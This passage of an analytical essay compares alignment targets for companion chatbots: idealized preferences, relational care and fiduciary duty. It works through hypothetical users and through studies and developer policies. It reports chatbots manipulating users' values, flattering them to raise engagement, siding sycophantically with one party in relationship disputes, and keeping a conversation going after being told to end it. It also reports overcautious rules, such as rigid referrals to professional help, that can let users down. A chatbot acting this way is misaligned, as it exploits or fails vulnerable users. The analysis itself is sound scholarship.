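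Theories of relational autonomy offer a way to judge whether Ruth's new values are her own. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), use the term for a family of views on which people are socially embedded. Other people help form a person's identity and the skills she needs to run her own life, and they can also damage both. On procedural accounts, Ruth's new values are her own if she has reflected on them in the right way, whatever they are. Substantive accounts also set conditions on what she values or on her attitude to herself, such as whether she trusts her own judgement.

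These theories suggest three questions about Ruth's year. Did she regularly hear from anyone who disagreed with the chatbot? Did it make her doubt her own impressions of people? Could she easily have stopped? The friend who gets her interested in jazz does better on these questions, because she can influence him in return, her other friends can tell her they dislike his taste, and he doesn't earn more if she spends longer with him. The difference is in the relationship, which explains why Carroll and colleagues could not find it in the scores that each version of a person gives.

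The same test applies when we like the result. A chatbot that used flattery to turn Nadia into a keen party-goer would have interfered with her autonomy just as much, even if she ended up with more friends.

An idealizer can reasonably include these conditions in the definition of a distorting influence, but then needs a theory of good relationships just to decide whose preferences to idealize. The relational target explains what went wrong without going through idealized preferences.

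It is less helpful in deciding what to do next. Ruth's new values may be her own by now even if she acquired them badly, just as people can come to love a career that a domineering parent pushed them into. The developer should stop the selective sympathy and tell Ruth about it, but it shouldn't campaign to change her back.

### A contented user whose daughter is neglected

Tom gets home at six and talks to his companion chatbot until nine. He is happy and well informed, but his six-year-old daughter has stopped asking him to play.

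Suppose Tom enjoys an evening with the chatbot 5 points more than an evening with Ella, but Ella's wellbeing is 10 points lower when he chooses the chatbot. Let w be the weight an informed Tom would give to Ella's wellbeing relative to his own enjoyment. He would want to put the chatbot away only if 10w > 5, which means w must be above 0.5.

| Weight an informed Tom gives to Ella (w) | His gain in enjoyment | Ella's loss, as he weighs it | Verdict under his idealized preferences | Ella's actual loss |
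|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | Put the chatbot away | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | Keep talking | 10 |

Most fathers would probably be in the first row. But this target protects Ella only as much as her father loves her, and the children of indifferent fathers need protection more.

A relational target covers Ella whatever the value of w. A preferentist can reach the same verdict by counting her preferences alongside Tom's, since her 10 points outweigh his 5, but must then give up the assumption that a chatbot with one user has to satisfy only that person. Adding up preferences also doesn't explain why Ella has a special claim on Tom. If a lonely neighbour would gain 12 points from his company, the sum would favour Tom spending the evening next door. A preferentist might reply, correctly, that children do better overall if parents put their own first, but this seems an indirect way to explain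 what a father owes his daughter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead build the limit into the assistant's role, so that the assistant doesn't promote its user's interests by placing unreasonable burdens on others. A companion chatbot has only Tom's side of the story, so it can't do much about his parenting and shouldn't interrogate him. It can still wrap up the conversation when he mentions that Ella is waiting for a story.

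Relational targets can also go wrong. Suppose the user is Ella's mother, who does nearly all the childcare and has one hour to herself after nine. A chatbot that kept sending her back to her family would repeat the old mistake of expecting women to look after others without limit. Kittay's concern for carers gives care ethicists a good reason to object.

### A user who wants the chatbot to stop

Ruth tells her chatbot to stop bringing up the club. Critics think care-based targets handle requests like this badly. If the standard is what Ruth needs, someone else might decide what that is and overrule her for her own good.

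Many users resent this kind of treatment. One person protesting the first withdrawal of GPT-4o compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Lai found rights-based language in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the others, but no significant difference in language about grief or attachment. In September 2025, as Wu notes, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through an emotional conversation, whatever the user had selected.

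Care ethicists reply that care includes finding out how the person responds to it. In *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022) draw on the philosopher Robin Dillon's idea of "care respect". Kantian respect often means not interfering, whereas care respect means responding to people as the particular individuals they are and helping them pursue their own ends. Seymour and colleagues give the example of guiding a visually impaired person without asking, which may be considerate but reduces the person's control over the situation.

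This answers part of the charge, but Ruth gains little if the chatbot hears her out and then brings up the club again. A care-based target needs a rule about when her answer is final. For an adult whose choice endangers nobody else, a clear refusal should normally be enough, except in emergencies such as a risk of suicide.

Idealizers are in a weak position to object to paternalism, because they also set aside what people say they want. Isaiah Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. A chatbot that tells Ruth she would want to go out if she were thinking clearly is claiming to speak for her, whereas a nurse who tells her she needs to get out more leaves her free to disagree. A careful idealizer can avoid this problem, since an informed Ruth might well want the actual Ruth to make her own mistakes.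 The chatbot should then defer to her, as it would under a good care-based target.

So under either target, the chatbot should stop encouraging her to go. It could ask once whether something happened at the club. But it shouldn't start telling her how much nicer it is at home, because she didn't ask it to encourage her to stay in. The company benefits when users make this request, so the chatbot also shouldn't prompt them to make it.

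The case would be harder if Ruth had said in January, "Keep reminding me, even when I'm in a mood." Then two of her actual wishes would conflict. The chatbot could drop the subject for the evening and ask her the next morning which instruction she wants to keep.

### Is care just what an ideal adviser would want?

A preferentist might argue that the relational target adds nothing new. If going to the club is good for Ruth, a fully informed Ruth would want it for herself. If she wouldn't want it, pushing her to go is meddling rather than care. So care requires whatever an ideal adviser would want.

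This is roughly right for Nadia, whose values are settled and who has nobody depending on her. In cases like hers, a developer can use whichever target is easier to apply.

It doesn't work for Tom, because his adviser doesn't represent Ella. The preferentist could give Ella an adviser too, but the two advisers might disagree, and resolving that would require a principle about what fathers owe their children. It also doesn't work for Ruth once the chatbot has changed her values, because her earlier and later selves have different advisers.

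Even a correct answer from an adviser doesn't determine who may act on it. A pollster who can predict your vote perfectly still isn't entitled to fill in your ballot. Ruth's sister, her doctor and the company that runs her chatbot might all know that she would be happier at the club. But her sister can nag her in ways her doctor can't, and the company should be especially cautious because it profits when she spends her evenings with the chatbot. Care ethicists ask who is responsible for acting and whether Ruth has had a say.

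Even if the two views agreed about every user, their explanations would differ, since a care ethicist can say that an informed Ruth would want friends because they are good for her. The difference affects what a developer should measure when it doesn't know what an informed Ruth would want. The idealizer would try to predict her considered preferences more accurately. The care ethicist would also look at the friendships themselves, including whether anyone at the club has noticed her absence.

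## Can a product that does not care be held to a standard of care?

When Ruth mentions that she slept badly, her chatbot replies that it has been worrying about her. If the chatbot has no feelings, that claim is false. Critics of care-based targets conclude that developers can't meet them, or can do so only by imitating care, which might make things worse.

### What a chatbot lacks

Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone, which means wanting to meet their needs for their own sake, from caring behaviour, which means meeting those needs for any reason. A nurse may grow fond of a patient, but would normally stop washing and feeding him if the hospital stopped paying. Assuming today's AI systems have no feelings, a companion chatbot can offer only caring behaviour, and only for as long as its developer provides it. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley says in Fortune (2026)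 that chatbots give people no meaningful connection because "there's nothing there".

A chatbot also has nothing to lose or gain. A friend who spends an evening with Ruth gives up scarce time, which is partly why the evening means something to her. Her chatbot can talk to a million other people at once, and she can't do anything for it in return. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that this deprives users of the sense of purpose people get from helping others. Li similarly suggested, after the student trial, that people need to give support as well as receive it.

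Care between people isn't always mutual either. A newborn does almost nothing for its parents, and Kittay built her theory around relationships of this kind. But the baby benefits from being looked after, while a chatbot that has no feelings gains nothing when a user stays up late to comfort it.

### Should developers remind users?

Earp and colleagues think that a developer who casts a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner faces a dilemma. If the developer keeps reminding Ruth that the chatbot's kindness depends on its programming and her subscription, she may be hurt that her friend doesn't really care. If the developer keeps quiet, she may believe that the chatbot has her interests at heart and tell it more than she otherwise would. The dilemma is milder for a chatbot in a professional role, because people expect to pay a nurse or a therapist.

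Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot might harm their mental health (WUWM, 2026). The risk is probably greatest for people who came to the chatbot because they were lonely, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide after sending a final message about wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

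Earp and colleagues expect users to confide more when they forget they are talking to a chatbot, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect them to confide more when reminded of it. Both could be right about different people, since some confide in a chatbot because it seems to care and others because nobody is there to judge them.

An interview study suggests that knowing the truth about a chatbot makes less difference than either side of the dilemma assumes. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The six-month study included interviews with all 18, four-week diaries from eight, two focus groups with seven people in total, and eight exit interviews. One man had created a romantic partner in ChatGPT. He knew the program didn't care about him, but said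 "your heart rate still goes up when you talk to her". When he cut back, he noticed something like withdrawal.

The sample was small and self-selected. Some of the same researchers wrote *All the Lonely People*, so the two studies may share participants. The interviews can't show how common such attachments are, but they show that someone can know what a chatbot is and become attached anyway. Reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot may therefore fail to weaken their attachment, and a developer who never deceives anyone may still have dependent users.

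### Is one-sided care dehumanising?

Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) object to simulated care even when users understand that it is simulated. For *Missing the human in AI*, the three researchers, from philosophy, human-computer interaction and law, each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. The chatbots promised to go running and share cookies with them, and one often claimed to have missed its user. One researcher started to feel sorry for the chatbot and bought it some jeans. The same researcher wasn't enjoying the conversations, but once kept chatting for another half hour after hearing that dinner was ready.

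Monti and colleagues start from the idea in care ethics that people care for each other because they recognize a shared vulnerability. On some accounts, a person's dignity depends on such relationships. Replika invites its users to offer real affection and trust, but it can't reciprocate. Monti and colleagues argue that this treats users as less than human, because they give genuine care and get an artificial substitute. They also worry that users will expect less of friendship and treat other people worse, and that organizations will replace human carers with software.

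The lack of reciprocity alone can't explain what is wrong here. A widow who talks to a photograph of her husband also confides in something that can't respond, and few people would say that the photograph dehumanises her. But the photograph doesn't tell her that it misses her, and nobody makes money when she talks to it for longer. The stronger complaint against Replika is that its company invites users to expect reciprocity and profits when they do, which it could stop doing without giving the chatbot feelings.

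The journals illustrate this argument but can't test it. The three researchers were mostly unimpressed by the 2023 chatbot they examined, so their experience is a poor guide to how a lonely person would experience a current one. The worry about how users will treat others rests partly on a correlation between seeing machines as human and seeing people as less human, which doesn't show that chatbots cause either. Monti and colleagues acknowledge that some users might benefit from practising social skills on Replika, but they prefer systems that bring other people into the conversation, such as Wysa, a mental health chatbot that also offers access to human therapists.

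### How seeming to care can deepen attachment

A developer who responds to these criticisms by training a chatbot to be more caring could cause the dependence the training is supposed to prevent, if raters reward replies that sound caring. The chatbot would then learn to sound caring, and Ruth might find it even harder to put down, much as people in the British trial were sadder to lose a relationship-seeking chatbot.

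Vecchione and colleagues suggest that this happens because a warm chatbot tends to agree with its user, agreement encourages attachment, and attachment can turn into dependence. Several participants tried to resist, some by writing standing instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them. One told it to end the conversation and ask no more questions, but it still replied, saying it wouldn't bother them. These are users' own accounts, so they can't establish that warmth caused the dependence, but they fit the trial's results.

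Muldoon and Parke call the result "cruel companionship", adapting the theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", which describes the pursuit of something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. In their version, a lonely person becomes attached to a product that can't give them the intimacy they want and may keep them from finding it elsewhere. Constant affirmation makes them rely on the chatbot to manage their emotions, and they get less practice at the difficult parts of human relationships. The company can change the chatbot's personality or price, while the user has almost no power over the company.

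The company may profit from this. Muldoon and Parke describe an engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a business that sells relief from loneliness can earn more if its customers stay lonely. They cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use and that advertising could increase this fivefold. At two hours a night, Ruth would bring in about $1.80 a month now and $9 with advertising.

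Muldoon and Parke offer a theory of how companion apps can trap people, but they don't claim that this happens to every user. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose developers have different financial incentives. Yet all of Vecchione and colleagues' participants used general-purpose chatbots, and some described the same reliance on constant affirmation. Changing how companies make money may therefore not be enough to prevent this reliance.

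If apparent care attracts and keeps customers, companies have a reason to advertise it. Replika's website has promised "The AI companion who cares". In *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (July 2026), Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warn of "care-washing", in which a company uses the language of care to disguise self-serving conduct. They fear that people will expect less of care once they accept that software can provide it, and that human carers will get even fewer resources. They also point out that caring for people often means discouraging them from using a product.

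The article calls for minimum standards and independent oversight of companies that use the language of care, so it does not reject care as a standard. Its first author, Caroline Green, also developed the six principles of care with Audrey Tang. One way to detect care-washing is to ask whether a company has ever accepted less use of its product because that was better for its users.

### Holding the company to the standard

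A hospital has no feelings, but we can still say whether it looks after its patients well. Tronto applies care ethics to institutions in this way. The people who work at a companion chatbot company can care about its users in the full sense, and the company can give them the time and authority to act on that care.

Some American campaigners also want to hold companies responsible, though not by appealing to care. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from a privacy group and two partners, treats chatbots as "products, not people" and compares a harmful one to a charger that starts a fire. EPIC (2026) reports that two members of Congress sponsored a federal version in July. Liability would give companies a reason not to injure people, but a company could avoid every injury and still do nothing for Ruth's friendships.

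Fiduciary duty is more demanding. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, doctor or lawyer, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the central duty, loyalty, as a shift from self-serving to other-serving conduct. In response to the objection that a tool can't be loyal, Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot.

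*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) explains why companies would owe a fiduciary duty to users. Developers control how a chatbot behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users come to rely on those decisions over time but can't check them. This power isn't enough to create the duty, since employers also have power over their employees without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that it does so by designing a product that expresses concern and invites reliance, even if the terms of service say otherwise. By this argument, the imitation of care that Monti and colleagues object to puts the company under an obligation.

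Lange derives four duties from this:

- **Loyalty:** the company must not put its own interests ahead of the user's.
- **Care:** it must make competent decisions and find out what it needs to know to make them.
- **Good faith:** it may change the product only for purposes consistent with the relationship the user has invested in.
- **Candour:** it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including about changes.

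A company can breach these duties without hurting anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business has done wrong even if the client makes a profit. This helps critics of companion apps, because the evidence of long-term harm is still weak. If a company let its interest in retention shape how the chatbot treated Ruth, it was disloyal to her whether or not she became lonelier.

Lange sees no conflict of interest in training on signals that track users' benefit. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, so relying on them is initially a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the ratings are misleading but doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on retention metrics creates a conflict of interest from the start. The company should remove the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should keep the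 conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs the chatbot's behaviour. If neither works, it has to stop the activity that creates the conflict.

Erickson would let companies address some conflicts of interest by disclosing them. Disclosure may not be enough for companion chatbots. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed already understood that companies wanted to keep them talking, and they kept using the chatbots because they had no better source of support.

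### What loyalty leaves out

Fiduciary duties cover much of what care ethicists want. Under Lange's duty of care, a company is at fault for not knowing that users are gradually withdrawing from other people if it could have detected this but never looked. This duty resembles Tronto's attentiveness, although the company would be looking for patterns across many users. But Lange presents the fiduciary account as a complement to care-based accounts, and the users described in earlier sections show why it can't replace them.

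| Situation | What loyalty requires | What care adds |
|---|---|---|
| The company would profit if Ruth talked for longer | Keep that interest out of the chatbot's design | Very little |
| Ruth stops mentioning the club | Act in her interests, whatever they are | Find out what happened and whether she wants help |
| Walter is housebound and has no visitors | Don't exploit his isolation | Have someone try to arrange company |
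| Tom's daughter goes without his attention | Put Tom's interests ahead of the company's | Take his daughter's needs into account |

A company could be loyal to Ruth while aiming at either her idealized preferences or what she needs from her relationships, because loyalty doesn't determine what her interests are. Fiduciary duty therefore limits whose interests a company may serve while it pursues either alignment target, and is not a third target itself.

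A fiduciary also owes its duties to particular people. Tom uses the chatbot and his daughter doesn't, so a company that owed loyalty only to its users would owe her no special duty. A developer who replaced care with loyalty would therefore lose one of the relational target's advantages over idealized preferences.

### Caring conduct without the warmth

A chatbot can also do helpful things without claiming to feel anything. On a club night, it could remind Ruth at ten to seven that she wanted to leave at seven, instead of saying it will miss her. Lange's duty of candour supports this, because it would limit a chatbot to commitments its developer can keep. A chatbot shouldn't promise to be there forever if the company might close next year.

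This preserves more of what is distinctive about care than loyalty does. The chatbot can still notice that Ruth is nervous, help her prepare and ask the next day how it went. It lacks concern for her own sake, and people disagree about how much that matters. By Tronto and Fisher's definition, much of this could count as care, provided someone at the company takes responsibility for it. Earp and colleagues hold that care in the full sense requires the right motive, so this would only be caring behaviour. A company could avoid the dispute by calling the service "support", which would also make care-washing harder.

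But plainer language may not prevent attachment. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study valued chatbots for being available at any hour and not judging them. A chatbot can do both without mentioning feelings. The researchers therefore propose what they call care-based accountability. Developers would let users set stopping points. They would also make the chatbot less engaging when a conversation becomes long or repetitive, and direct people to other help if they rely on it heavily while in serious distress.

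The case for an easy exit doesn't depend on care ethics, since a company that was loyal to Ruth or just respected her wish to leave would provide one. Deciding how warm the chatbot should be is harder. A cooler chatbot might suit Ruth, who has a club to go to, but at three in the morning Walter might experience it as one more person losing interest in him. A company could be equally loyal to both and still choose the wrong level of warmth for one of them, unless it finds out what each needs and how each responds.

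## Which target has been put into practice, and does it reduce the harm?

Anthropic asks its model Claude to aim for a mix of the two targets. OpenAI relies more on limits, though it also wants ChatGPT to protect users' ties to other people. Recent models seem to reply better to people who are becoming too attached. But there seems to be no evidence yet that adopting either target has made users less dependent or less isolated.

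### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude may still fall short of it. OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), includes a general principle of maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI added emotional reliance to its expectations for ChatGPT in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT should now recognize when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and encourage them to contact people offline and seek professional help.

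| What the developer asks for | Developer | Standard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection | Anthropic | Idealized preference |
| Be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | Anthropic | Role-based norm |
| Give emotional support while caring that the person has other support | Anthropic | Care |
| Avoid flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation | Anthropic | Limit on harm |
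| Give users as much autonomy as is safe | OpenAI | Actual preferences, within limits |
| Don't optimize for revenue or useless time on site | OpenAI | Limit on engagement optimization |
| Encourage offline contact when ChatGPT becomes someone's main support | Search Engine Journal, on OpenAI | Care, and a limit on harm |

Anthropic illustrates its test of reliance with a person who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Relying on Claude is fine in that case, but not if the person has said they want to improve. Similarly, if Ruth has told Claude that she moved to the city hoping to make friends, Claude has a reason not to become her whole social life. If she hasn't said anything like that, Claude has to predict what she would endorse, and it faces the difficulties of estimating idealized preferences.

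In its comparison with a friend, Anthropic observes that we return to good friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is close to the distinction between liking and wanting. A chatbot would fail this test with the users in the British trial who wanted it more and liked it less each week, if that pattern continued.

The two tests can give different results. After a year with a chatbot that has talked her out of valuing friendship, Ruth might sincerely endorse her reliance on it, even though a trusted friend would never have influenced her that way. Anthropic mostly leaves such conflicts to Claude's judgement because it worries that training on narrow rules has broad side effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to put protecting itself ahead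 of meeting people's needs.

An episode from autumn 2025 supports that worry. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory of past conversations, it added instructions to keep a professional emotional distance and watch for signs of dependency. The blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects that one of the listed signs was a user saying that talking to Claude helps. Most people who say this are probably fine, and a chatbot that became distant would punish them for being grateful. One commenter added that a user with no other relationships might need the one with Claude to reconnect with people. The post suggests Claude could be trusted to notice real problems without the instructions, but offers no data on how often such problems occur.

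Relying on judgement also has a drawback, since outsiders can check whether a chatbot followed a rule more easily than whether it judged well. Anthropic's weakest aim is for people to leave their conversations with Claude "feeling better off". The French participants enjoyed their AI conversations and still became lonelier, so a developer that measured only whether people felt better off would miss the harm. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider long-term flourishing, which is harder to measure.

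The constitution covers Tom's case better than a target based on his preferences alone. Anthropic distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests Claude should still consider, so Tom's daughter counts even though she isn't the user. OpenAI's commitment to "user benefit" doesn't mention people other than the user, and it doesn't define benefit. Ruth's two hours a night might count as beneficial if judged by how she rated each session, or as a waste if judged by whether she would regret them on reflection.

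OpenAI's aim of encouraging offline contact addresses relationships more clearly than the rest of its approach, but it does little for someone like Walter, who has no visitors. OpenAI also added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

A written standard also has little effect if training rewards something else. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Training had moved the model away from a reasonable target.

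### Testing the replies

OpenAI built a set of difficult test conversations to check whether ChatGPT follows its policy on reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* explains that language models grade each reply on whether it breaks the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that 50.7% of GPT-5's replies passed in August 2025 and 97.6% passed in the version of 3 October, so the failure rate fell by about 95%.

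Other measurements show smaller improvements. OpenAI also examined real traffic and had independent mental health clinicians grade replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that replies fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. The estimate for emotional reliance was 80%, but *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* notes that experts saw only a 42% reduction in undesired answers.

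These figures are compatible, since the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, the automated test compared two versions of GPT-5, and real traffic includes many easier conversations. The experts' figure is the best guide to whether a thoughtful person would notice the difference. A developer can train a model to satisfy an automated grader without making its replies much better, and a test that a model passes 97.6% of the time leaves little room to measure further progress.

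All of these measurements assess the chatbot's replies. Suppose ChatGPT tells Ruth, in the words a clinician would choose, that it is glad to help and hopes she will see her friends. That reply gets the same score whether she goes to the club or thanks ChatGPT and keeps typing until midnight.

OpenAI also estimates that about 0.15% of users show signs of emotional reliance in a given week, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users (The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025). This counts only people whose reliance shows in what they type. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that OpenAI's detectors probably miss many cases of psychosis and suicidal thoughts, because its estimates for both are well below the rates in the general population. Reliance may be even easier to miss, since someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention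 it.

The INTIMA benchmark, which Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published in 2025, measures companionship behaviour more directly. Its 368 prompts are based on 31 behaviours that appear in users' accounts of companionship with AI. The researchers classified replies from four models as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models, which included a version of Claude. But neither of our targets implies that a boundary is always better. A warm reply might be good for Walter at three in the morning and bad for Ruth at ten to seven on a club night, and a single prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell these cases apart.

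### Whose side does the chatbot take?

A chatbot can damage its user's friendships without mentioning its own relationship with the user. If it agrees every time Ruth complains about someone at the club, she may come to think worse of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured this kind of agreement in real conversations.

The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or abandoning its view when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude often agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest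 into ordinary friendliness.

Part of the explanation is that people argue with Claude more about relationships. They pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Someone who is sure that a friend has betrayed them, for example, is likely to object to a balanced answer. Across all the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without.

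Anthropic then wrote artificial scenarios containing the same kinds of pressure. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. This shows how a developer can put a target other than satisfaction into practice, by training on a written standard instead of users' approval. To test the result, Anthropic had newer models continue from partway through real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

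This is encouraging, because the test was designed to make it hard for the newer model to change course. But Anthropic changed many things between the two models and can't say how much the new scenarios contributed. Models in the same family also did the training, the grading and much of the measuring, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed, although people checked a small sample of the grades.

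Anthropic didn't follow up with users after their conversations either. Among people seeking guidance, 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. The company says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. In Ruth's case, it would be useful to ask whether she ever spoke to the friend she had complained about.

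### Looking for dependence in whole conversations

A single reply rarely shows that someone has become dependent. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, therefore looked for patterns in conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They listed 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge whether a feeling is justified, and 35 kinds of harm that might result. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people coded each transcript.

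At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained about 61% of the messages with such a behaviour. Visible harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% is not an estimate of how many users are dependent. The two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. Someone who asked a chatbot about its life as a spy would count towards the 63.2%. This figure and OpenAI's 0.15% measure very different things in very different groups of users.

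The study also doesn't show that overreliance leads to harm. "Dependency" is one of the 35 harms and "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours, so some of the overlap between the two lists comes from how they were defined. Nguyen and colleagues make no causal claim, and they found that the behaviours didn't always come with harm.

The transcripts contain a good example of how a sensible rule can hurt someone. One user's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist instead of working things out alone. She replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The chatbot's message would have passed a check on whether it recommended professional help. Under a care-based target, the chatbot would also have to take her reply into account and help her look for something she could afford.

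The researchers next tested whether open-source language models could detect the 14 behaviours automatically. The models met the study's standard for 12 of them. The other two were the behaviours closest to emotional dependence: saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, and compulsively returning to the chatbot. These were also the rarest, with five examples and one example respectively, so the failure may only reflect a lack of test data.

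Transcripts are poor evidence of compulsive use or lost friendships. Compulsive use shows in when and how often someone returns to the app, and friendships are lost outside it. Only 63 of the participants had usable dates in their chat histories. Half of those histories covered less than about two and a half hours, though a few very long ones raised the average to 92 days. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about individual conversations but little about how dependence develops.

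A much larger share of the detectors' warnings would also be false in a real app, because real cases are rarer there than in the test. Suppose that in a test where one message in five shows emotional dependence, a detector finds 90% of those messages, and 90% of the messages it flags are real cases. In the donated conversations, only about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. At that rate, among 10,000 messages, the detector would correctly flag 126 and wrongly flag about 247, so about two out of three warnings would be false. The real share might be lower, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included confusing examples in their test.

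False warnings matter less if the response is gentle. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a user keeps deferring to a chatbot, it could ask what they think before giving an opinion. They argue that a developer should need stronger evidence for more intrusive steps, and that automated detection alone should never justify the most serious ones. They also warn that monitoring for dependence means watching people's most intimate conversations, and that a company could use what it learns to keep them talking. This misuse is possible because the signs that a user needs help to leave also show that the user is likely to stay.

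OpenAI is already working on risks that develop slowly, but for harms other than emotional reliance. *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one of the places where OpenAI's safeguards can fall short. *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes summaries that help ChatGPT notice signs of self-harm or harm to others spread across many messages. It mentions possible extensions to biology and cyber safety, but not to emotional reliance.

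### Why a company might not follow its own target

A companion chatbot may be harmful because it has the wrong target or because the company behind it has the wrong incentive, and the remedies differ. A charity that wants to help lonely people but measures success in minutes of conversation has the wrong target, and could fix the problem by measuring something else. A company that knows Ruth would be better off at the club but earns more when she stays in has the wrong incentive. A better theory of alignment won't help her much unless the company also has a reason to act on it.

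Charging a subscription instead of selling advertising doesn't remove the problem. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that most companion apps are free at first and charge for extras such as voice calls. Suppose a company can build either of two chatbots for Ruth. The first keeps her talking for 60 hours a month, and she stays for two years. The second helps her make friends, which is the better choice for her under both targets. She talks to it for 25 hours a month and leaves after nine months because she no longer needs it. Each hour costs the company 5 cents to provide. The company could either earn 15 cents an hour from advertising or charge a subscription of $10 a month.

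| | Keeps Ruth talking | Helps her make friends |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit from advertising | $6.00 | $2.50 |
| Total profit from advertising | $144.00 | $22.50 |
| Monthly profit from a subscription | $7.00 | $8.75 |
| Total profit from a subscription | $168.00 | $78.75 |

With a subscription, the helpful chatbot makes more money each month, because Ruth uses it less. It makes less in total because it works.

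The company can earn the larger sum without openly rejecting either target. Nobody knows exactly how many hours an informed Ruth would want. If reasonable estimates run from 20 to 50, the company can choose 50 and call it her idealized preference. It can interpret a relational target to suit itself just as easily, by presenting the chatbot as a romantic partner and pointing out that partners like to spend their evenings together. When a company makes claims like these in public, it is care-washing.

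These numbers are invented, and other effects could reverse the result. If Ruth recommended the helpful chatbot to two people who then behaved as she did, the company would earn about $236 from the three of them. It would also gain from avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. But lonely people may have few friends to tell, and a company is less likely to notice a user who has moved on than one who cancelled in anger.

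A company that removes every engagement metric from training would still need to check whether its chatbot maximizes engagement. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop at which thirteen researchers sorted chatbot features by whether developers had intended them. They placed maximizing engagement near the border between intended and unintended. It can be a deliberate commercial choice, but they thought it could also emerge when a developer optimizes for helpfulness and coherence.

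In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. They describe how subscriptions, memory limits and model changes can turn an emotional attachment into a technical and economic one. A teenager who has spent a year building a shared history with a character loses it by switching to another app. The researchers recommend letting users take their data with them and giving them technical and emotional support when they leave. These measures would weaken a company's hold on its users under either target, so whether a company adopts them is a good test of its sincerity.

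### What the law requires

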